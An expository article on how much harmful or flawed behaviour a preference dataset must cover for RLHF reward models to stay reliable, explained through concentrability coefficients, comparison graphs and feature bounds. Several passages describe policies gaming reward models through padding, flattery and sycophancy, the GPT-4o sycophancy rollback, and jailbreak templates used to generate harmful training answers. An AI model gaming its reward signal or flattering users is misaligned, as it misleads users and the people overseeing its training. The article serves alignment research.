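# How much coverage of bad behavior a preference dataset needs for reliable reward signals

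## What does it mean for preference data to cover bad behavior?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on judgments about which of two or more responses is better. Developers use it because nobody can write a formula for a helpful, honest and harmless response, but most people can compare two responses and pick one. The judgments are collected in a preference dataset, where each prompt has two or more responses and a label marking the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from this dataset to score any response, and the scores then guide the language model's training. Bad responses therefore have to score low, and the comparisons are the main evidence about which responses are bad. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, puts the cost of collecting them at hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, so it matters how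 much bad behavior a dataset needs and what kind.

### One comparison, from prompt to policy

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), takes its running example from PRISM, a public dataset with feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries on the answers of 21 language models. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. An older model, Flan-T5-XXL, answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, then added that political positions change and suggested checking a recent source. GPT-4's answer is labeled as the chosen response and the Zuma answer as the rejected response.

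That label records only a ranking. As Lambert points out, a chosen response only has to be better than the alternatives shown beside it, and every response in a comparison may be wrong. The label also doesn't record why the response was chosen. GPT-4's answer was correct, but it was also longer and more cautious, and any of these could explain the preference.

To get from rankings to scores, developers assume something about how people choose. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model. Each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a true reward $r^*(x,y)$, which nobody observes, and the chance that a judge prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

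$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 4 has a 98% chance.

The reward model $r_\phi(x,y)$ is an estimate of $r^*$. Usually it is a pretrained language model whose last layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number; $\phi$ stands for its adjustable parameters. Training looks for the $\phi$ that makes the observed labels most probable, which amounts to minimizing the loss

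$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big],$$

where $D$ is the preference dataset, $y_w$ the chosen response, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over the comparisons. If the Ramaphosa answer scores 2 points above the Zuma answer, this comparison adds about 0.13 to the loss before averaging. If it scores 2 points below, the comparison adds about 2.13, and training shifts $\phi$ so as to reverse the order.

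The loss depends only on the gap between two scores. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to the South Africa question would not change the loss, so a high score means only that an answer ranks above other answers to the same prompt.

The last step trains the language model itself, which in this setting goes by the name of policy: a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses to each prompt. It starts as a copy of a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically a model that has already learned to follow instructions by imitating example answers. Training then searches for the policy that maximizes

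$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts, and the first term is the average score of the policy's own responses. The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ averages $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over those responses, and the positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference policy. A response that has become a thousand times more likely than under the reference policy incurs a penalty of about $6.9\beta$ each time it appears, so its score must be roughly that much higher to offset the penalty.

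In practice the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, an algorithm raises the probability of the high scorers, and the cycle repeats. No person judges any of these new responses. (Some developers skip the separate reward model and fit the policy straight to the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimization. The comparisons still supply the evidence about what is bad.)

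### Distribution shift

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the standard recipe, in which both responses in every comparison come from the model that later serves as the reference policy. At the first step of reinforcement learning, the policy therefore still produces the kind of text the reward model was trained on. Each update moves the policy further from that starting point while the reward model stays fixed, so the reward model is soon scoring responses unlike those in its training data. Statisticians call this mismatch distribution shift.

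Suppose, hypothetically, that the reference policy gives a certain kind of answer once in 100,000 replies. A dataset of 50,000 comparisons of two replies each, sampled from that policy, will contain about one such answer, and quite possibly none. If training then makes the answer common, say one reply in twenty, the reward model has to score it 5,000 times in every 100,000 replies after training on one example or none.

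The reward model's score for that answer is an extrapolation. The score may well be right, because the reward model began as a language model trained on a great deal of text, but the comparisons give little reason to rely on it. Accuracy on held-out comparisons doesn't justify relying on it either because, as Liu and colleagues stress, those comparisons come from the old distribution of responses and the policy now writes from a new one. Training also pushes the policy toward high scores, including scores that are mistakenly high. Past some point, further optimization can raise the learned reward while the true reward falls, which is called overoptimization.

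The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference policy, but the policy can still be some way from the preference data if the data didn't come from the reference policy or something like it, and often they didn't. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, lists earlier checkpoints of the model, deliberately adversarial generators, and people writing alternatives by hand as other sources of rejected responses. The safety comparisons in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a technical report on an Nvidia language model, used responses from five different open-source models.

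Coverage is how well the responses in a dataset represent the responses a policy would produce, so the same comparisons may cover one policy well and another hardly at all. In offline reinforcement learning, the study of learning from a fixed body of data, the concentrability coefficient measures coverage. It bounds how much an error measured on the data can grow on a policy's own outputs.

### Covering the request and covering the answer

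The prompt, the response or both may differ from a reward model's training data. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested these cases separately by translating English prompts, responses or both into French, Spanish and German. The distinction also matters for harmful behavior, because a dataset may contain many dangerous requests but no examples of dangerous answers.

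*Skywork-Reward* (2024), a paper on building reward models, gives the example of a request for how to make a bomb. It pairs a refusal with a detailed procedure and marks the refusal as the chosen response. The data therefore contains both the request and a harmful answer, which is labeled as worse than the refusal.

Suppose the developer had instead sampled two responses from a model that already refuses such requests. Both would be refusals, perhaps one curt and one that explains itself and suggests a chemistry course. The label would provide some information about tone. Someone searching the prompts would find the bomb question and might count it as covered, but no comparison would show how a working procedure ranks against a refusal.

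Harmful answers can also be in the dataset without helping much. Suppose the developer compares one bomb-making procedure with a less complete one. Even with the pair of refusals added, no comparison includes both a procedure and a refusal. The loss depends only on the score difference within each comparison, so adding the same constant to both procedures' scores leaves it unchanged. With only these two comparisons, bomb instructions could score far above a refusal. Comparisons on other prompts, or what the reward model learned in pretraining, would have to keep them below it.

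Pairs like these make up much of at least one widely used dataset. PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety-training dataset, contains comparisons in which both responses are safe, both are unsafe, or one is safe and the other unsafe. According to *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), 51,166 of its more than 300,000 comparisons, about one in six, are of the mixed kind. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) used a language model to judge the safety of each response in 43,452 comparisons from the dataset, and it classed 82.2% of the chosen responses as unsafe. "Chosen" means the safer of the two, so by that model's judgments, most of those labels rank one unsafe answer above another.

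They found a different gap in the single-turn part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, where the judge classed 87.2% of the rejected responses as safe. Responses in HH-RLHF are often rejected because they are less helpful, and the count includes ordinary questions, for which even the worse answer would probably be safe. Still, the figure shows that the number of rejected responses is a poor guide to how much harmful material a dataset contains.

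Whether a response is bad also depends on the prompt. Nearly the same refusal is a good answer to a question about building a bomb and a bad answer to one about baking bread, so a dataset has to cover combinations of prompt and response. *Nemotron 3 Nano* and *Skywork-Reward* both use refusals as the rejected response when the request is harmless, to keep the reward model from learning to score every refusal highly.

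### Three kinds of bad behavior

"Bad behavior" lumps together failures that call for quite different data.

When people think of bad behavior, they usually have in mind openly harmful content such as weapon instructions, hate speech and harassment. This content is fairly easy to label, since a rater or an automatic classifier can usually recognize it, but it is harder to obtain. A reference policy with some safety training refuses most of the time, so ordinary sampling yields pairs of refusals, and developers have to generate the missing answers deliberately. *Nemotron 3 Nano* used two methods. It wrapped harmful prompts in jailbreak templates, which are wordings designed to get past a model's refusals, and it also gave the prompts to models directly and used a classifier to pick out the harmful replies.

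Answers that are plausible but wrong, or subtly harmful, pose the opposite problem. They turn up in ordinary samples because models produce them in ordinary use, but raters may not notice what is wrong. Anyone can check who governs South Africa, but Zhao gives a harder case in which one answer to a medical question is cautious and the other is shorter but omits a critical caveat. A hurried rater might well choose the shorter one, and collecting more such labels would reinforce the mistake.

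Users can also like harmful behavior. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, released on April 25, 2025, after which the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began rolling the update back three days later. To cover this kind of behavior, a dataset needs expert or at least patient labelers, and pairs of responses that differ in the relevant behavior. Zhao notes that obviously bad rejected responses may teach coarse refusal or formatting habits and little about truthfulness, while pairs that are too similar lead to noisy and expensive labels.

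The remaining kind of bad behavior exploits quirks of the reward model. In the South Africa comparison, the correct answer was also the longer one. A reward model trained on many comparisons like it may learn to reward length itself, and the policy will then pad its answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists verbosity, formatting, inflated politeness and sycophancy among the surface features that a policy can exaggerate in this way. A padded answer may be harmless, even correct, but it is bad because the reward model scores it higher than it deserves.

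A developer can guess some of these quirks beforehand, and length is an obvious guess. But a particular reward model's quirks depend on how its training turned out, so the most direct way to get examples is to optimize against that model and label the outputs.

These categories can overlap. Sycophancy misleads the user and also exploits a reward signal that favors agreement. A fabricated argument may fool both a human rater and a reward model, making it hard to say whose weakness the policy has exploited. The distinction is useful mainly because different data is scarce in each case: harmful responses in the first, trustworthy labels in the second, and in the third, responses that do not exist until optimization begins.

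### Reliable for whom, how far, and how closely?

Whether a dataset has "enough" bad behavior depends partly on which policies the reward model has to score correctly. A developer could require small errors on every policy that the optimizer might reach. A weaker standard is that training on the scores, with some caution about poorly covered responses, produces a policy about as good as one particular good policy. The two standards may require very different data.

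The coverage needed also depends on how much the policy is optimized. A heavy KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference policy, so a modest dataset may be enough. With a small $\beta$ and a long training run, the policy can reach responses that the reference policy would almost never produce. A claim that a dataset suffices is therefore incomplete without a limit on how far the policy may move, such as a maximum KL divergence from the reference policy.

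The size of the tolerable error also needs stating. Write $J(\pi)$ for the average true reward of a policy's responses, $\hat\pi$ for the policy that training produces, and $\pi^*$ for the good policy that it should match. A natural requirement is

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest shortfall that the developer will accept. An average of this sort suits a fault like padding, which does a little damage often. It suits bomb instructions badly: a policy that supplies them once in 10,000 requests may lose almost nothing in average reward, unless the true reward for such an answer is enormously negative. For rare and severe behavior the tolerance is better put as a maximum rate of harmful answers on the prompts that invite them.

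Given a source of comparisons and a limit on how far the policy may move from its reference, the question is which bad responses the dataset must contain, and how many, to keep the trained policy within the chosen tolerance.

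## How does offline reinforcement learning measure coverage?

Offline reinforcement learning trains a new policy on a fixed log of past decisions and their results. Hospital records are a standard example. They show what physicians did and how patients fared, and researchers don't want to experiment on patients to fill the gaps. As with preference data, the new policy will make different decisions from the people or systems that produced the log.

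In the simplest case, the policy acts once, giving one response to a prompt. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) treats the prompt as the situation and the response as the action, and the log records a noisy numerical reward for each response. Coverage is easier to define when these rewards are visible than in preference datasets, which record comparisons instead and need their own coefficients.

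### From errors on the data to errors on the policy's outputs

Let $\mu(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the source of the log gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and suppose that prompts follow the same distribution $\rho$ in the log and in use. The density ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\mu(y\mid x)$ is how many times likelier a response is under the policy than in the log. The largest such ratio is the policy's concentrability coefficient:

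$$C_\pi = \max_{x,\,y}\ \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}.$$

A coefficient of 1 means the policy behaves exactly like the source of the log. The coefficient is infinite if the policy can produce any response the source never would.

Now suppose that the reward model's average squared error on the data is $e$. On the policy's own outputs it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[(r_\phi - r^*)^2\big] = \sum_{x,y}\rho(x)\,\mu(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\,\big(r_\phi(x,y)-r^*(x,y)\big)^2 \;\le\; C_\pi\, e.$$

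The equality comes from multiplying and dividing by $\mu$. The inequality replaces every density ratio with the largest one, which is valid because squared errors are never negative. So the policy's average score differs from its average true reward by at most $\sqrt{C_\pi e}$.

In the earlier example, training raised an answer's frequency from one reply in 100,000 to one in 20, a density ratio of 5,000. Suppose the reward model scores this answer 10 points too high and every other answer correctly. On data from the reference policy, the average squared error is 100/100,000, or 0.001, which looks very good. On the trained policy's outputs, it is 100/20, or 5. The error grows by the full factor of 5,000 because all of it falls on the answer with the largest ratio.

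The bound on the average score is looser. It allows an error of $\sqrt{5{,}000 \times 0.001}$, or about 2.2, but the trained policy's average score is too high by only 0.5. Jiang and Xie (2025) describe several tighter coefficients in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*. One replaces the largest density ratio, 5,000, with the average squared ratio on the data, which is about 251 here if all the other answers become rarer by the same factor. The bound then falls to about 0.5, almost exactly the actual error.

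A KL penalty does little to keep the density ratio small. In this example the ratio is 5,000 for the answer, but the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.38, because the logarithm of 5,000 is about 8.5 and the policy gives that answer in just one reply in 20. Jiang and Xie call the logarithm a very weak regularizer for this reason.

### Every policy, or one good policy

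A learner that simply picks the policy with the highest average score needs the data to cover two policies. Write $\hat J(\pi)$ for a policy's average score under the reward model. Since the chosen policy $\hat\pi$ scores at least as high as the good policy $\pi^*$,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \big[J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The loss is therefore at most the amount by which the reward model underrates the good policy plus the amount by which it overrates the chosen one. Each policy's coefficient limits the error in its own rating. Because nobody knows before training which policy will be chosen, the guarantee has to use the largest coefficient of any candidate policy. This is the all-policy concentrability coefficient, $\max_{\pi} C_\pi$. A pessimistic learner, which scores each policy by the lowest reward still consistent with the data,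 needs only the single-policy coefficient, $C_{\pi^*}$.

The difference matters because the log size required by the standard guarantees grows in proportion to the coefficient. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes single-policy coverage as a substantially weaker assumption, since all-policy coverage requires a highly exploratory dataset. However, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that nobody can compute the single-policy coefficient $C_{\pi^*}$ exactly from the data, because it depends on the best policy, which is unknown.

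*Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) shows how far apart the two coefficients can be in a problem with one situation and two actions, or "arms". One arm is good, and the source of the log nearly always chose it. Suppose, for illustration, that the source chose good arm A 99.9% of the time and bad arm B 0.1% of the time. The policy "always A" then has a coefficient of about 1.001, while "always B" has one of 1,000. If the source never chose B, the coefficient of "always B" is infinite, and so is the all-policy coefficient.

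Liu, Agarwal and colleagues point out that finding a good policy should still be easy here, because the log contains plenty of evidence about A. They conclude that all-policy concentrability is too strong a requirement. But a careless learner can go wrong. Suppose that A gives an average reward of 0.8, while B gives a reward of 1 one time in ten and otherwise 0. A log of 1,000 decisions will include B about once. If that one trial gave a reward of 1, a learner that compares average rewards will choose B, whose true average is 0.1. If B never appears, the learner's estimate for it depends entirely on its model's assumptions about untried arms.

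This is the simplest case of the problem of covering bad behavior. Suppose the prompt asks for bomb-making instructions, A is a refusal and B is a working procedure. A reference policy that refuses 999 times in 1,000 produces data with many examples of A and almost none of B. The all-policy coefficient therefore grows as the source behaves better. Liu, Agarwal and colleagues make the same observation about medical records, where decisions with a poor prognosis may be rare or absent because physicians avoid them.

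An infinite coefficient means only that a reward model can be accurate on the log and still be arbitrarily wrong about B. A developer can add examples of B or make the learner discount its reward estimates for arms that rarely appear in the log.

### Why some coverage is necessary

If a log leaves out an important action, no algorithm can learn that action's reward from it. In *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Jiang (2019) set this case aside as trivial and proved that in some problems no log of reasonable size is enough, even if the learner chooses what goes into it.

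Their example is a tree in which the learner picks one of several actions at each step and receives a reward only at the endpoints, or leaves. Every leaf gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, except for one where the probability is slightly higher, $1/2+\varepsilon$. With two actions and 20 steps there are 1,048,576 leaves, and the rewards at the others don't help locate the better one. The number of samples needed to find it is proportional to the number of leaves divided by $\varepsilon^2$. The concentrability coefficient is correspondingly large, because if the logged data is spread evenly over the leaves, a policy that always goes to one of them has a density ratio of 1,048,576.

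A written response is also a path through a tree that branches at each token (a word or word fragment). With 50,000 possible tokens and 100 positions, there are about $10^{470}$ responses. In any dataset's distribution, at least one response must have a probability of $10^{-470}$ or less, and a policy that always gave that response would have a coefficient of at least $10^{470}$. So no dataset can literally cover every policy. A usable guarantee has to apply to only some policies, or assume that the rewards of different responses are related.

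The tree's hidden leaf is better than the rest, so the example is an argument for covering good behavior. If the hidden leaf were much worse than the others, the task would be easy, because the learner could choose any leaf that the log showed to be ordinary and never visit the bad one. The result therefore establishes that some kind of coverage is necessary, but not that a dataset must contain bad examples.

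### When rewards are delayed

In the tree, the learner is given the state that each action leads to. In many other problems it isn't, and it has to estimate a value function, which is the total reward it can expect from each state onward. Chen and Jiang conjectured that in these problems, even all-policy concentrability and a set of candidate value functions that includes the correct one are not enough together. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved this in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

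In this construction, the learner makes one real decision, between a safe action and a risky one. The safe action leads to a known reward. The risky action leads at random to one of many intermediate states, from which the learner either wins or gets nothing. The probability of winning is either 1/4 or 1/2, and the learner only has to find out which, because the risky action is better than the safe one only if the probability is 1/2.

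The problem is hard because the log includes extra states that no policy can reach. They look like the reachable intermediate states, but lead either to nothing or to an ending whose reward never appears in the log. In one version of the problem, half of the intermediate states are reachable, and a quarter of the visits to those end in a win. In the other, a quarter are reachable, and half of the visits to those end in a win. In both versions, one in eight of the log's entries from intermediate states leads to a win, and the other outcomes are also equally common. The learner can tell the versions apart only from repeated entries for the same state, so the log must grow at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states, which may be enormous. This is true even though the concentrability coefficient is at most 16 and the learner has only two candidate value functions to choose between.

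Foster and colleagues call this over-coverage. If the log contained only reachable states, estimating the probability of winning would be trivial. They also prove a somewhat weaker result for logs that real policies could have produced, in which the misleading states are reachable but overrepresented. Stronger assumptions remove the barrier. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (Zhan, Huang and colleagues, 2022) obtains a guarantee with only single-policy coverage by giving the learner a second set of candidate functions, which must include the correct density ratio. Foster and colleagues note that the barrier also disappears when transitions are deterministic.

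That last exception applies to single-turn responses. Adding a token produces a known, longer text, and the reward model scores the finished response, so there is no unknown transition. The density ratio can still be very large, because for a whole response it is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the policy makes each of 200 tokens 10% more likely than the source of the data did, the whole response becomes about 190 million times more likely.

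The barrier can apply to long agent trajectories. An agent that browses the web or runs code can't be sure what result it will get, and an action may cause harm many steps later. A developer who tries to learn the long-run value of such actions from logs alone has no general guarantee of success, even with good coverage. The problem is milder if the agent can act in its environment during training. In the construction above, a learner free to try both actions would need a number of attempts that doesn't depend on the number of states.

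A reward model that scores whole trajectories still needs coverage of whole trajectories, which is harder to get than coverage of individual steps. Jiang and Xie illustrate this with a problem that has one state and two actions. If a fair coin flip chose each action in the log, each action's density ratio is at most 2 under any policy. Over 30 steps, however, a policy that always takes the same action makes its sequence of actions about a billion times likelier than coin flips do. Measuring coverage step by step is valid only if the current state contains everything that matters for what follows; otherwise, the ratio must compare the probabilities of whole histories. For example, an agent's log might include many trajectories in which it opens a password file and many in which it emails a stranger, but none in which it does one and then the other.

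### Coverage through shared features

Density ratios don't account for similarities between responses, even though reward models generalize from one response to similar ones. A model that has learned to give a blunt poison recipe a low score will probably give a polite one a low score too. Feature-based coverage takes this generalization into account.

Suppose that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r^*(x,y)=\theta^\top\psi(x,y)$, where $\psi(x,y)$ is a list of numbers describing the response and $\theta$ holds the unknown weights. If the reward model has the same form, its error is also a weighted sum of the features, $u^\top\psi(x,y)$, where $u$ holds the mistakes in the weights. The coefficient then becomes

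$$C^{\text{feat}}_\pi = \max_{u}\ \frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[(u^\top\psi)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(u^\top\psi)^2\big]},$$

the most that any mistake in the weights could grow between the data and the policy's outputs. It can be finite when the density ratio is infinite.

For example, suppose one feature is 1 when a response contains a poison recipe, the other is 1 when it is polite, and each is 0 otherwise. Half of the data are blunt recipes, with features $(1,0)$, and half are polite refusals, with features $(0,1)$. A policy that always writes polite recipes, $(1,1)$, has an infinite density ratio because the data contain no such responses. But if the weights on these features are wrong by $u_1$ and $u_2$, the average squared error is $(u_1^2+u_2^2)/2$ on the data and $(u_1+u_2)^2$ on the policy's outputs. The second is at most four times the first, so the feature-based coefficient is 4.

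Shared features can save a developer from collecting every combination of recipe and tone, but the data still has to include some recipes. If only one response in 10,000 is a blunt recipe and the rest are polite refusals, the coefficient rises to about 10,001. With no recipes at all, it is infinite, because any weight on the recipe feature fits the data equally well. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) makes the point that if the pool of data doesn't cover the features the best policy uses, no choice of which responses to label can make up for it. The same algebra applies to the features of a harmful policy.

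All this assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features, which may be false. Whether a refusal is good depends on the request, so adding a fixed weight for "refusal" to a fixed weight for "dangerous request" can't give the right scores. The model needs another feature for the combination, and the data must cover that feature too. The assumption also helps less when rewards are delayed. Foster and colleagues discuss earlier results in which efficient learning is impossible even though the data cover every feature and the value function is a weighted sum of those features. In one case, with only two states, even infinite data don't identify the best policy.

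The last layer of a reward model built from a language model is linear, so the score is a weighted sum of features, but training also changes those features. Practitioners sometimes treat the features as fixed and calculate uncertainty from them. Jiang and Xie note that the theoretical guarantee then no longer holds. If the network represents a new kind of harmful answer much as it represents harmless ones, the calculated coverage will look good even though the score can be badly wrong.

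## What changes when the data are comparisons instead of rewards?

The coefficients above apply when the log has a reward, however noisy, for every response. A preference dataset only has labels on pairs of responses. Each label depends on the difference between the two rewards, so coverage has to be measured over pairs.

### Responses as a graph

In the earlier bomb-making example, no comparison linked the two refusals to the two procedures. Call the refusals A and B, the incomplete procedure C and the working one D. Suppose labelers compared A with B 100 times and C with D 100 times, and usually preferred A and C. If each response is a point and each compared pair is joined by a line, the graph has two separate pieces:

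A ——— B  and  C ——— D

Here are two sets of scores that a reward model might learn from these labels:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals on top | 2 | 1 | −3 | −4 |
| Procedures on top | 2 | 1 | 9 | 8 |

In both rows, A is 1 point above B and C is 1 point above D, so the loss is identical. A million more comparisons of the same two pairs would not help choose between the rows.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, connect this problem to a standard object in graph theory. With one prompt and a separate score for each response, the coverage of the data reduces to a Laplacian matrix, which here is

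$$\Sigma = \frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0&0\\-1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&-1\\0&0&-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

If $u$ is a change to the four scores, $u^\top\Sigma u$ is the average squared change in the gaps that labelers judged, or $\tfrac12(u_A-u_B)^2+\tfrac12(u_C-u_D)^2$. When this is zero, the labels provide no evidence for or against the change. Raising all four scores equally always gives zero, but this is harmless because a policy's choice among responses to one prompt depends only on the gaps between their scores. Raising only C and D by the same amount also gives zero, but this is dangerous because it changes their gaps with A and B. This can happen only because the graph is in two pieces. In a connected graph, only an equal shift of all the scores gives zero, and requiring the scores to sum to zero rules that out.

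One comparison of B with C would connect the graph only weakly. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, bound the error in the estimated gap between two responses by treating the graph as an electrical network in which each comparison is a resistor. The main term in their bound grows with the square root of the effective resistance between the two responses, and a second term depends on how well connected the whole graph is. Their theory is for large graphs, but the resistances are easy to calculate for this small one. Repeating a comparison $m$ times divides its resistance by $m$, and resistances along a chain add. With 100 comparisons of A with B, one of B with C and 100 of C with D, the resistance between A and D is 0.01 + 1 + 0.01 = 1.02. A million more comparisons of C with D would lower it only to 1.01, whereas 99 more of B with C would lower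 it to 0.03.

Mixed pairs, which make up one in six pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF, connect acceptable answers to unacceptable ones in the comparison graph. How developers select pairs can also reduce the number of connections. For example, *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) finds that choosing the best of many sampled responses concentrates the comparisons on fewer pairs and can weaken connectivity.

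### Differences between features

With shared features instead of a separate score for each response, a comparison on one prompt can inform scores on another. As Liu and colleagues explain, fitting a linear reward model to comparisons is logistic regression on feature differences. With the features $\psi$ and weights $\theta$ used earlier, the difference in the $i$-th comparison is $z_i=\psi(x_i,y_i^1)-\psi(x_i,y_i^0)$, and the Laplacian generalizes to Zhu and colleagues' covariance matrix

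$$\Sigma_D=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n z_i z_i^\top .$$

A feature that has the same value in both responses cancels out of $z_i$. In the poison-recipe example, numerical rewards for equal numbers of blunt recipes, $(1,0)$, and polite refusals, $(0,1)$, gave a coefficient of 4 for a policy that writes polite recipes. If labelers instead compare these recipes with these refusals, every difference is $(1,-1)$ or its reverse. Labelers prefer the refusals, but this could be because recipes are bad or because politeness is good. A reward model that attributes the whole preference to politeness fits the labels perfectly and scores a polite recipe as high as a polite refusal. The coefficient for comparing those two responses is infinite.

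Comparing polite refusals with blunt ones would solve the problem, because their difference, $(0,1)$, isolates the value of politeness. If the dataset also has mixed pairs, these comparisons between harmless answers can supply the missing evidence about harmful ones. Adding pairs of recipes that are all equally blunt wouldn't help, because every feature would cancel.

Zhu and colleagues bound the error in the estimated weights $\hat\theta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

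$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma_D+\lambda I}\le c\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2},\qquad \gamma=\frac{1}{2+e^{-LB}+e^{LB}}.$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the vector of true weights, $d$ is the number of features, $n$ is the number of comparisons and $c$ is a constant. The weight vector has length at most $B$, the feature vectors have length at most $L$, and $\lambda$ is a small positive number that keeps the matrix invertible. The factor $\gamma$ is the slope of the preference curve at a reward gap of $LB$.

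The squared norm on the left is the average of $(u^\top z_i)^2$ over the dataset plus $\lambda\|u\|^2$, where $u=\hat\theta-\theta^*$. The bound therefore limits the average error in the gaps between responses that labelers compared. For a new pair with feature difference $z$, the error can be up to $\sqrt{z^\top(\Sigma_D+\lambda I)^{-1}z}$ times this norm. This factor is modest when the dataset contains many similar differences and very large when it contains almost none. In a direction with no data, the term $\lambda B^2$ permits an error of about $B$ or more, so the bound adds nothing to the original assumption about the size of the weights.

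The guarantee also depends on the number of features, which Liu and colleagues list as 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 8,192 for LLaMA 70B. Even without the factor $\gamma$, the guarantee is useful only when the number of comparisons is well above the number of features. The result assumes that the features stay fixed during training.

### A concentrability coefficient for comparisons

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend the analysis beyond linear rewards. Suppose the two sides of each comparison come independently from distributions $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$. For a candidate reward $r$, let

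$$e_r(y,y')=\big[r^*(y)-r^*(y')\big]-\big[r(y)-r(y')\big]$$

be its error about the gap between two responses to the same prompt. For a good policy $\pi^*$ and a reference distribution $\mu_{\text{ref}}$, their coefficient is

$$C_{\text{pref}}=\max\left\{0,\ \sup_{r}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*,\,y'\sim\mu_{\text{ref}}}\big[e_r(y,y')\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu_0,\,y'\sim\mu_1}\big[e_r(y,y')^2\big]}}\right\}.$$

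The numerator is how much a candidate reward understates the good policy's advantage over the reference, and the denominator is the candidate's typical error on the data. The coefficient is large if some candidate reward fits the data well but badly understates that advantage.

The reference distribution is necessary because comparisons can't determine the reward of a single response. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two actions, whose features are $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. Both actions have the same first feature, so comparisons can't reveal its weight, which is needed to calculate either action's reward. Subtracting one action's features from the other's cancels the first feature and leaves only the second, whose weight the labels do determine. Zhu and colleagues suggest subtracting the most common feature vector in the data, while Zhan and colleagues recommend $\mu_1$ as the reference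 distribution. If the reference is the good policy itself, the coefficient is 0.

With $\mu_1$ as the reference, $C_{\text{pref}}$ is at most $\sqrt{C_{\text{tr}}}$, where $C_{\text{tr}}$ is the largest density ratio between $\pi^*$ and $\mu_0$ for a complete response or trajectory. Zhan and colleagues' guarantee for a pessimistic learner requires a number of comparisons that grows with $C_{\text{pref}}^2$, so in the worst case the number is proportional to $C_{\text{tr}}$, as it was with numerical rewards.

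The bound assumes that the two responses in each pair are drawn independently. Under that assumption, a source that gives harmful answers 10% of the time would produce mixed pairs 18% of the time, and these would usually connect the graph. The four-response dataset violates the assumption. Each response makes up a quarter of the data, so no policy has a density ratio above 4. But if the reference is the whole dataset, the coefficient for "always A" is infinite, because the labels don't determine how A compares with C and D. A developer could create the same problem, which ordinary density ratios would not reveal, by filtering out mixed pairs or by sampling both responses from a model that always refuses some prompts and always complies with others.

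If the reference contains only the refusals A and B, the coefficient is finite. A pessimistic learner could then choose A even if the data contain no mixed pairs, because some reward consistent with the labels puts C and D far below the refusals. A learner that relies on one fitted reward model could still choose C or D.

### Judging long runs as wholes

Labelers may compare complete agent runs instead of short answers. Zhan and colleagues show that a density ratio of $C$ at each step can become $C^H$ for a run of $H$ steps, as in the earlier coin-flip example. Over 20 steps, a per-step ratio of 2 can become $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576. In the example used in their proof, the data never contain the good run, so its ratio is infinite.

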